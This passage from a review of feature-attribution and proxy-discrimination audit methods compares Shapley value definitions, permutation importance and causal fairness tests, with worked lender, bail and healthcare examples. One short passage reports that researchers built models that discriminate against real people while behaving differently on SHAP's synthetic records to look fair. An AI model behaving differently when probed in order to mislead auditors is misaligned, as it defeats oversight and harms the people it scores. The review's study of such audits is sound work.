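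They also compared both versions on linear models, where they took the correct contribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional values came closer to this product, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. But for a linear model this product is the interventional value, so the test could only measure how accurately the software estimated it.

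Aas and colleagues use the conditional definition because they think v(S) should be the best guess of the model's output given only the inputs in S, and the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knew only that the applicant owned a home should expect approval with probability 0.95, not 0.5. By this standard, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and they developed ways to estimate the conditional averages more accurately. Their reasoning is sound for an observer guessing the lender's decision from partial information, but the lender has the whole form and reads only the income entry.

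In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that interventional values can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models.

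The zero correctly indicates that the new model does not use the sex entry. Frye and colleagues describe conditional values as measuring dependence on "the information content of each feature" instead of the model's algebraic dependence. That information may matter a great deal to an auditor, because other inputs could be carrying the effect of sex. But an auditor who saw only the conditional values could not tell whether the developers had removed sex from the formula.

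In another experiment, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes/no facts about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten facts, 1,024 in all, and calculated how much accuracy each fact added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values. This suggests that for an accurate model, conditional values mostly measure how well each input predicts the outcome, rather than how much the model relies on it.

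Frye and colleagues prove that any two models with the same outputs on the real population have the same conditional values. An investigator could therefore estimate these values from a long enough log of decisions, without querying the model. But the values can't distinguish two criteria that would produce the same decisions throughout the log. If income and ownership always agreed, the income rule and the home-ownership rule would both give each input 0.25. At 95% agreement, the input a rule uses gets only slightly more than the other, 0.275 against 0.225. With interventional values, the input the rule uses gets 0.5 and the other gets 0.

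### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose choosing between interventional and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation. A refused borrower wants to know about the bank's model, which calls for interventional values. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease uses a model only to study the disease. Conditional values may suit the biologist better because they spread credit over all the inputs that carry information about the outcome.

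To test which kind of Shapley value would better help a borrower lower their predicted risk of default, researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten inputs to their averages in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking sometimes led them to change inputs that had little effect on the model's prediction.

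This result follows from arithmetic. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, so the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Resetting the input to the average changes the log odds by that amount. Resetting inputs in the order of their interventional values therefore lowers the predicted risk at least as fast as any other order. The experiment illustrates what interventional values mean, but it doesn't show that real borrowers would benefit from them. Borrowers cannot reset their age, and changing one part of their finances may change others.

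For the biologist's case, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But interventional values worked about as well as conditional values when the lasso was replaced with a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs. That regression took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

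In a third experiment, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of inputs to explain, its conditional value was not zero, although the model had never received it. They suggest using this property to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive characteristic, but note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can do the same. They also conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. Of the two aims, it is the only one suited to finding a decision criterion.

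### Applicants who could not exist

Interventional values and unrestricted shuffling also have a serious drawback, because they combine entries that never occur together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model then has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data. Partial dependence has the same problem.

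To measure how correlation distorts permutation importance, the researchers simulated an outcome from ten inputs with known coefficients. The first five all had a coefficient of 1, and the first two had a correlation of about 0.9. They then trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on samples of 2,000 cases. In the forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. In the linear models, which extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear, it ranked the inputs correctly.

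A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was closely correlated with x1. A random forest learned to respond almost entirely to x1 where there were data. It had no nearby cases for combinations of a high x1 and a low x2, so it averaged over distant ones, and its output varied with x2. Shuffling x2 produced many such combinations and made x2 look important.

Whether that result is an error depends on what is being measured. Hooker and Mentch wanted to measure x2's effect on the outcome, and x2 has none. But the forest does use x2 by Tschantz's test, because changing x2 alone changes the output for some values of x1. This rarely happens for real people, so an investigator should check where the output changes before telling an applicant that x2 mattered.

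Extrapolation can also make attributions implausibly large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interaction terms to a data set of Boston house values. When they shuffled one zoning variable without restriction, it got an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values is only about 84. For one house with a predicted value of 6, the property tax rate had an interventional Shapley value of 448, because the calculation included impossible houses with predictions as low as −1,000. The problem was much smaller for a random forest fitted to the same data.

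Borgonovo and colleagues propose ways to keep shuffled records realistic. One method converts every input to a bell-curve scale, predicts each input from the others, and shuffles only the part that the others cannot predict. This reduced the importance of the zoning variable from 220 to 0.72. Another method, based on artificial copies of the inputs, reduced it only to 54, so the measured importance depends heavily on the technique.

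Even if the restricted shuffle worked perfectly, its importance scores would depend on the correlation between inputs as well as on their coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values for Hooker and Mentch's ten-input formula. The first input's coefficient is always 1, but its restricted importance falls from 0.167 when the inputs are independent to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9.

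Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, removing an input and retraining the model. This shows how well a new model could do without the input, which is useful for deciding what data to collect. A model of the lender retrained without income would rely on home ownership instead and still be right 95% of the time. Income would look almost dispensable, even though the lender uses it to decide every case.

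Frye and colleagues give the strongest evidence against interventional values as explanations of individual decisions. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs each. In normal records all 20 inputs were close together, while in the 1% that were outliers the first five were at the opposite end of the scale. An outlier detector classified every record correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five inputs. The interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more noise. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional method had mixed entries from different records, which created new outliers, and the detector's correct responses to them distorted the averages.

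Still, an investigator can't avoid unrealistic records altogether, because only they can separate two inputs that always agree in the population. Interventional values average over thousands of such records to produce one number, which is a weakness because a few extreme outputs can dominate the average in a complicated model. The lender's form is simple enough to avoid this problem.

A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial records that SHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

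### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues reject Shapley values as a general measure of importance in either form. They show that conditional values depend on how many inputs the analyst chooses to list. Suppose the lender's form also asks whether the applicant pays property tax, and the answer always matches home ownership. The lender ignores this entry too. With three inputs, income comes first in a third of all orders, where it adds 0.5, and later in the rest, where it adds 0.05. Its conditional value falls from 0.275 to

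⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.2.

Home ownership and property tax get 0.15 each. They record the same fact, and together they now get more credit than income, the only variable the formula uses. The interventional values are still 0.5 for income and zero for the others.

Other objections apply to both versions, even when the inputs are independent. If a score multiplies its inputs together and each input averages zero, every input gets an equal share of the credit for every person, however much the input values differ in size. The shares are equal because the method averages over all orders of adding the inputs, and a person can't learn from them which input to change. Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP values but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

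These are good reasons not to treat the size of a Shapley value as a measure of how much an input mattered, but they are weaker objections to using interventional values to check whether a model uses an input at all. An input that the model ignores always has an interventional value of exactly zero. A nonzero interventional value, if the software computed it accurately, therefore proves that the model responds to that input somewhere, whereas a nonzero conditional value does not.

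### Adding causal knowledge or grouping the inputs

Some researchers have tried to divide the credit using knowledge of how the inputs affect each other. As Kumar and colleagues describe them, asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If a steady income enables people to buy homes, income always comes first, and the approved applicant's conditional values become 0.5 for income and zero for ownership. If an analyst believed instead that owning a home leads to steady work, ownership would come first and get 0.45, leaving 0.05 for income.

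*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal knowledge to explain individual predictions, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several variables together requires causal context. This knowledge helps in advising an applicant, who wants to know what would happen if her life changed and not just one entry on her form. But the lender's formula is the same whichever causal assumptions are true, so an attribution that drops from 0.5 to 0.05 when the analyst changes her causal assumptions about the housing market can't describe that formula alone.

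A simpler response is to credit correlated inputs as a group. Aas and colleagues propose adding up Shapley values within groups of dependent inputs, and *groupShapley* (2021) computes values for groups directly. If income and ownership form one group, the group gets 0.5 under both the interventional and the conditional definition. In general, the two definitions agree when the groups are independent of each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one set of correlated inputs, while attributions to groups can succeed.

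When the evidence cannot separate correlated inputs, crediting them as a group avoids overclaiming. An investigator who has only a log can then defend a statement such as "the decision depends on income, ownership or both". But if one input is a protected attribute and another is a legitimate ground, the legal question is which of them the decision depends on, and a group attribution cannot answer it.

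### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Even with uncorrelated inputs, an attribution may not show how a model would respond to a change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for her is +2. Her score is already at its maximum and any change in x would lower it, but the positive value might lead her to conclude that a higher x would help. A value of zero can also mislead, because in a linear model an applicant with exactly the average income gets an interventional value of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it.

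Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and a baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

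The proof works by changing the model's scores for inputs far from the person's own. Suppose a score depends only on income, and an applicant scores 50. In one model, slightly more income would raise her score, and in another it would lower it. Because the method is complete, the value of income is 50 minus the average score. Adjusting the scores of people whose incomes are far from hers can make the average 40 in both models. Income then has a value of +10 in both, so she can't tell from this number whether earning slightly more would raise her score.

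The theorem expresses this as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviors near a given person:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behavior among all models that have it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out among all models that lack it. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit. The result applies to the worst case, and it requires inputs that take many values and a class of models that can represent nonlinear functions, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not cover the lender's two yes/no inputs.

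Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They used attribution methods to infer whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the given case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

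Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose an output can change by at most L for each unit of change in an input, and the investigator wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. She tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if any output changes by more than ε. This test never reports an effect that is absent, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

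1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, require roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. That is feasible for a company testing its own model but probably not for a rejected applicant using a web form.

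### Methods that disagree

People who use several attribution methods often get conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) gave this problem its name and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had met it in their daily work. Disagreement need not mean that anyone made a mistake. In the lender example, home ownership has an interventional value of zero and a conditional value of 0.225, and both calculations are correct.

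*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as how to fill in missing inputs and which baseline to use. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. A loan officer who saw the two values for home ownership would need to know which definition produced each one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may reduce confusion for developers, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. Two methods that both give credit to correlated inputs can agree that home ownership affected a loan decision even if the lender ignored it. The training also changes the model, so it can't help with a system already in use.

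*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) defines importance by the relationship between inputs and outcomes in the population, and uses a fitted model only to estimate that relationship. It converts correlated inputs into independent hidden variables, measures the importance of those variables, and then passes the credit back to the original inputs.

When the relationship is linear and the variables are normally distributed, the measure reduces to an older formula that is easy to apply. For example, a score might equal x1 and not depend on a second variable, x2. If both variables have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, x2 receives ρ²/2 of the credit and x1 receives the rest. At a correlation of 0.95, x2 receives 45% and x1 receives 55%, almost the same split as the conditional Shapley values in the lender example.

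Du and colleagues say explicitly that their scores describe how observed variables carry a shared signal, which may be what a geneticist studying genes that act together wants. They also suggest using the scores to audit black-box models and diagnose proxy behavior. An auditor could use the scores to choose which variables to test, but she would still have to change x2 in the model itself to find that the output stays the same.

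## Measuring reliance on a characteristic through its proxies

The interventional Shapley value of race is zero for any model that does not take race as an input. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight widely used tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole in the United States, including COMPAS, and found that none uses race. Three also leave out some inputs that correlate with race, such as education or neighborhood. Decisions can still correlate with race through the remaining inputs, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much they do.

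### Training without the attribute

Suppose a model predicts an outcome that equals x + 2S, where S is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that S rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of x. A model trained on both inputs gives x a weight of 1. If the developer deletes S, training gives x a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The arithmetic is the same as in omitted-variable bias, but here 2 is the weight the model actually uses to score everyone, rather than an analyst's mistaken estimate.

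The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a remedy in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The developer trains the model with S included, so x gets its own weight of 1. The model then scores everyone using the population average of S instead of each person's value.

The table compares the three models for two groups of equal size. The average of x is 1 in the protected group and 0 in the other, and its variance within each group is 0.25.

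| Model | Formula | Gap between the groups' average scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S included | x + 2S | 3 | 0 |
| S left out | 2x + 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| S averaged out | x + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap of 1 that remains after averaging is the difference in x itself. The remedy reduces accuracy because the extra weight on x had improved predictions by using x as a proxy for each person's group.

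An investigator with query access could find that the model without S gives x a weight of 2, but she could not tell from the model alone that half of this weight stands in for group membership. To learn that, she would need data that include S, so that she could refit the model with S as an input.

### A test on New York defendants

Yang and Dobbie tried the remedy on 264,379 New York City criminal cases from 2008 to 2013. The defendants were Black and white men released before trial, and the models predicted who would miss a court date. The inputs included age, criminal record, past missed appearances, type of charge and average income in the county of arrest. Among defendants with the same inputs, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely than white defendants to miss court.

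Leaving race out changed the other weights slightly. A charge of driving under the influence lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points when race was an input and by 7.2 points when it was not. White defendants faced this charge three times as often as Black defendants, so it served partly as a proxy for being white when race was left out.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

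| Model | Black share of released defendants | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

They calculate that averaging race out, rather than omitting it, would have led to the release of about 1,700 more Black defendants during the period. They also report eight more missed appearances, but the 0.02 percentage point difference in the table implies about 26 across the roughly 132,000 simulated releases.

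The proxy effects look modest in these data, although the abstract calls those in commonly used tools "substantial". Deleting race raised the Black share of released defendants by almost six percentage points, and removing the proxy effects added less than one more. The other inputs together explained only 8.5% of the variation in race, so they were poor substitutes for it. The proxy effects might differ in a model that used home addresses or schools.

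Averaging race out removes only the weight that an input gains by standing in for race. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, criminal records will overstate Black people's risk, and their scores will stay too high. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and know of no systematic correction. Partly for this reason, they trained one model only on white defendants, whose records are less likely to have been distorted by biased policing. But when the simulation released 70% of defendants instead of half, that model released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the model that left race out.

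Comparing weights with and without an attribute can also give a false alarm. Tschantz describes two inputs that always equal each other and the outcome. Ridge regression, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, gives each input a weight of 0.5 when both are included and a weight of 1 when it is the only one. An auditor comparing these weights will conclude that whichever input they suspect is a proxy for the other.

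### Removing everything that predicts the attribute

Auditors often cannot retrain the model. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that instead edits the data until the other inputs no longer predict the attribute, then runs the unchanged model on the edited data. The attribute's indirect influence is the resulting loss of accuracy. A second version, which works better for inaccurate models, measures influence as the share of the model's decisions that change.

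To remove race from income, for example, the procedure ranks incomes separately within each racial group. If there are two groups, and the person at the 80th percentile earns $50,000 in one and $30,000 in the other, the procedure assigns both people the midpoint, $40,000. Doing this at every rank gives the groups identical income distributions while keeping people in the same order within their own group. The procedure then repeats this for each of the other inputs, except that for categorical inputs it changes as few entries as it can to give every group the same proportions in each category.

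Suppose home ownership were a protected attribute, and an auditor applied this method to the lender who approves on steady income alone. 95% of owners and 5% of everyone else have steady income. The method would bring both figures to 50% by changing the income entries of 45% of applicants, and the lender's decision would change for each of them. Home ownership therefore has an indirect influence of 0.45, although the lender's formula does not include it.

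Adler and colleagues show the same thing with artificial data. They trained a decision tree that used only column A, while column B was always twice A and column C was its negative. Removing A reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing B or C reduced it to 53%. An older method, which scrambles one column at a time, correctly identified A as the only column that mattered to the tree. The large drops for B and C are false alarms when the goal is to find the decision criterion, but they are the intended result when the goal is to find which columns' information reaches the output.

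The two kinds of test also gave different results on census data. For a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, scrambling sex changed almost none of the predictions. Removing everything that predicted sex changed 13% of them, and doing the same for race changed 8%.

The method can also miss a proxy because it edits one input at a time. Suppose two yes/no inputs are each true of half the people in both groups, but they always match in one group and always differ in the other. Each input has the same distribution in both groups, so the procedure leaves the data unchanged. A model that approved people whose two inputs matched would separate the groups perfectly, yet the method would measure zero indirect influence. For this reason, Adler and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the procedure removes all influence.

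### Finding a proxy inside the model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search the model's own calculations. A model has proxy use of an attribute S if some part of it, P, meets two conditions: the result of P is closely associated with S, and changing that result can change the output. P can be a single input, a condition in a decision tree or a sum of several terms. The strength of the association is

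1 − [H(P|S) + H(S|P)] / H(P,S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if P and S each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent. The influence of P is the probability that the output changes when P's result for one person is replaced with its result for another person chosen at random.

The association has to run in both directions. In the researchers' example, a bank serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends only in the white ones, the condition in its formula predicts applicants' race, so this is proxy use of race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, this is not proxy use, because the condition does not predict race even though zip code still does.

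Datta and colleagues also describe a bank that hides its use of zip code as a proxy for race by offering loans to people with little interest in them. The bank approves very interested applicants from white zip codes and uninterested applicants from Black ones. If half of each group is very interested, both groups have a 50% approval rate, so comparing the rates shows no disparity. But zip code still divides applicants by race and affects every decision.

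This definition requires sight of the model, and Datta and colleagues prove that some such requirement is unavoidable. They list four properties that a definition based only on inputs and outputs ought to have:

- A model that responds to the attribute itself uses it.
- Replacing the attribute with a calculation that always gives the same value makes no difference.
- Adding inputs that the model ignores makes no difference.
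- A model whose inputs carry no information about the attribute does not use it.

No definition can have all four properties, as an example with a coin flip shows. Let a ⊕ b be 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. Each applicant's file contains a coin flip X and a code W = X ⊕ S, where S is the characteristic. A model that returns W ⊕ S responds to S and so uses it. Because X ⊕ W always equals S, the developer can replace S with X ⊕ W, and the model should still count as using S. But the output is now W ⊕ X ⊕ W, which equals X. The model ignores W and returns a coin flip that is independent of S, so it should not count as using S.

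Datta and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the program as written. This example would count as proxy use of S because the program calculates S on the way to its answer, even though the calculation cancels out. For anyone concerned with the decisions themselves, that is a false positive, because no query could distinguish this program from one that returned X directly, which would not count as proxy use.

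The method also flags the lender, because steady income has an association of 0.55 with home ownership and an influence of 0.5 on the decision. Datta and colleagues expect cases like this and leave it to a person to judge whether each use is acceptable. In one test, they deleted gender from census data and trained a decision tree to predict high income. The tree's first condition used family relationship, which reveals gender through the entries "husband" and "wife". In a model of Japanese credit decisions, joblessness was more closely associated with gender than the model's output was, but they suggest a lender might have a good reason to use joblessness.

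The search can miss a proxy spread over many terms that each have little influence. A developer who wants to hide a proxy can also rewrite the program so that no single part reveals it. The implementation covers decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists. Datta and colleagues expect deep neural networks to need new techniques.

### Following causal paths

A variable can be correlated with an attribute for different reasons, and some researchers think the reason should decide whether a model's use of the variable is objectionable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and look for paths from the attribute to the decision. An analyst can label a variable on such a path "resolving", meaning its influence is acceptable, or a "proxy", meaning it is not.

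One example of a resolving variable comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path from gender through department to admission is acceptable, and only other paths count as discrimination. Someone who thinks the university steered women toward those departments could reject that label and conclude from the same data that admissions were discriminatory.

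For a proxy P and a model's output R, their test of proxy discrimination is whether

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

This intervention changes the proxy in the world, along with everything the proxy affects, whereas the influence test, which Tschantz takes from Datta and colleagues, changes one input and holds the others fixed. Suppose each unit of neighborhood wealth raises a person's credit score by 0.5, and a model adds 2 points for each unit of credit score. Even if neighborhood wealth were removed from the inputs, each unit of it would still add 2 × 0.5 = 1 point through the credit score. The model passes the causal test only if it also subtracts 1 point per unit of neighborhood wealth, which cancels the effect. The model then uses neighborhood wealth according to the influence test but has no proxy discrimination according to the causal test, so an investigator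 looking for the decision criterion needs the influence test.

Whether home ownership affects the lender's decision depends on facts outside the lender's formula. If a steady income lets people buy homes, ownership has no causal path to the decision, but if owning a home helps people find steady work, it does. The formula and every decision in the log could be the same in both cases. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited data on the attribute, the features and the outcome cannot always show whether an objectionable path exists, even after the analyst has labeled the resolving variables. The analyst must add causal assumptions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that these definitions require a valid causal graph, so an error in the graph can produce a false alarm or hide a real path.

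Kusner and colleagues apply the idea to individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the definition, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | x, a).

The left side is the distribution of predictions for a person with features x and attribute a. The right side is what that distribution would have been if the same person's attribute had been a′. To calculate the right side, the analyst infers the background factors that explain the person's features, changes the attribute, and recomputes the features and the prediction.

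Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let U be 1 for aggressive drivers and 0 for other drivers, and let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. U and A are independent, and each is 1 for half the population. A person's preference for red cars is X = U + A, and their accident risk is U.

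| Model | Formula | Gap between equally aggressive drivers from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| A left out | 0.5X | 0.5 |
| A averaged out | X − 0.5 | 1 |
| A included | X − A | 0 |

Only the model that uses group membership treats equally aggressive drivers alike, because it can subtract the part of the color preference that comes from the group. Leaving group membership out creates a gap, and Pope and Sydnor's method doubles it. Their method works well when group membership predicts the outcome directly, as in the x + 2S example, but fails when group membership distorts an input.

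Counterfactual fairness also treats every causal effect of the attribute on the decision as unfair. If gender affects which department people apply to, an admissions rule that depends on department fails the test, even if most people would accept the rule.

### Whether race is something one could change

To apply counterfactual fairness to race, an analyst has to say what a Black applicant's record would look like if she were white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misrepresent categories like race and sex. A graph of the Berkeley case shows department choice as a separate effect of sex. In their view, such patterns are part of what makes sex a social category, so an analyst can't change someone's sex in the graph while holding its social meaning fixed, and has to decide which of these patterns are unjust before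 using the graph.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that tests for discrimination do not need to change anyone's race. A researcher who sends employers identical résumés under different names changes a signal of race, which is an ordinary intervention. Kilbertus and colleagues, writing earlier about algorithms, considered interventions on race "notoriously difficult to conceptualize" and recommended intervening on proxies such as names or the language people speak at home.

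The reply is convincing for experiments on a decision-maker's response to a signal, although someone still has to decide which signals indicate race, since a first name can also suggest age or class. It helps less with counterfactual fairness, which concerns a person's whole history rather than one line on a form. An investigator who only wants to know whether a model uses an entry doesn't need to settle the question, because she can always change the entry.

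### A proxy for the outcome

A model can also learn to predict the wrong thing. Tschantz distinguishes this problem from proxy discrimination with the example of a parole board that wants to know who will commit another crime but has data only on who was convicted again. Reconviction is a proxy target because it stands in for reoffending, whereas a zip code that stands in for race is a proxy input.

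The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input.

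The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. When the researchers simulated giving places to sicker Black patients instead of healthier white ones, the Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

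They also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore had a large effect on the share of Black patients in that group, even when the available inputs stayed the same.

Averaging race out would not reliably have fixed the problem. Suppose a patient's yearly cost is 2 points per illness, minus 1 point for Black patients. A model trained on illnesses and race gives race a weight of −1, and averaging race out gives equally ill patients the same score. A model trained on last year's cost and race gives race a weight of zero, because last year's cost already includes the deduction. Averaging race out then changes nothing, and Black patients still score a point lower than equally ill white patients. The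 commercial algorithm's inputs included past costs as well as diagnoses.

Someone who believed that the score measured illness would not have learned this even from an accurate list of the algorithm's inputs and weights. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

### Proxies and legitimate grounds

Auditors who agree about a model's formula can still disagree about whether it uses a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz test whether a variable stops predicting the outcome once an analyst controls for the protected attribute. In the x + 2S example, x loses half its weight when S is included, so it is half a proxy by this standard. In the New York data, a charge of driving under the influence keeps about 89% of its weight when race is included, and age keeps about 93%, so both predict missed court dates mostly independently of race. Yang and Dobbie still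 count the small remainder as an unwarranted effect of race, because they want a rule that does not depend on case-by-case judgments about which proxies are acceptable.

Tschantz doubts that any single test can define a proxy. A genetic test for the sickle-cell trait correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia. To deal with such cases, some researchers count a variable as a proxy for an attribute only if the attribute predicts the outcome better than the variable does. Tschantz instead lists seven relationships among the variable, the attribute and the decision, such as whether the model also uses the attribute itself and whether using the variable causes a difference between groups. The case for calling something proxy discrimination is stronger when more of these relationships hold and when they hold more strongly. This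 approach fits how people ordinarily use the term, but it doesn't give auditors a cutoff.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, point out that a trait relevant to doing a job well may also be a reliable sign of membership in a protected group, because past inequality has affected who acquires it. A more accurate model would not separate the trait's relevance to the job from its correlation with the group. If Barocas and Selbst are right, some disputes about proxies are about how much inequality an employer may pass on when it uses relevant information, and no measurement of the model can settle them.

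The result of controlling for the attribute also depends on what other variables the data contain. Yang and Dobbie report that Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive of new offenses but left it out of its risk tool because race was itself a proxy, "standing in" for things like poverty and poor schools that the commission could not easily measure. If zip code and race both reflect poverty, and race reflects it better, adding race to the model will reduce the weight on zip code. An auditor would conclude that zip code had been a proxy for race, but adding a good measure of poverty might have reduced the weight on both.

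Recent lending figures do not show which explanation applies. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, leaving out sensitive attributes. With logistic regression, the approval rate for a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group was 67% of the rate for other applicants. A neural network predicted defaults more accurately but lowered this ratio to 58%. Giving some applicants more weight during training raised the ratio to 85%, with only a small loss of accuracy.

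The neural network may have been better at reconstructing the missing attributes, or it may have made better use of financial differences between the groups. Among applicants who repaid, the logistic regression also approved the marginalized group 16.5 percentage points less often. Such a gap can arise from different default rates alone, as with false positives in COMPAS, so it does not show reliance on a proxy either. Retraining the same models with the sensitive attributes included, and comparing how they weight the other inputs, would give more direct evidence.

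## Testing explanation methods on models whose criterion is known

Outsiders could not check explanations of COMPAS against its full formula because the company kept the weights secret. Researchers test explanation methods on models whose decision criterion they already know. They build data or a model around a chosen criterion, correlate another input with it, and see which input the explanation identifies.

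A model may ignore a feature planted in its training data, so planting one does not establish what the model uses. If every X-ray that shows cancer also carries a timestamp, a model can predict cancer from the tumor, the timestamp or both. If an explanation then omits the timestamp, either the method missed it or the model never used it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this flaw in an earlier test on photographs of dogs and birds. Its designers had matched each animal to a type of background and assumed that a correct explanation would point to the background, but a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

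### Forcing a model to use one feature

To ensure that a model relied on a known feature, Zhou and colleagues weakened the other evidence in the images. They kept each image's original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, which limited the expected accuracy of a model using only the original image to max(r, 1 − r), or chance at r = 0.5. They then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label, so any model that did well on new images had to be using the artifact.

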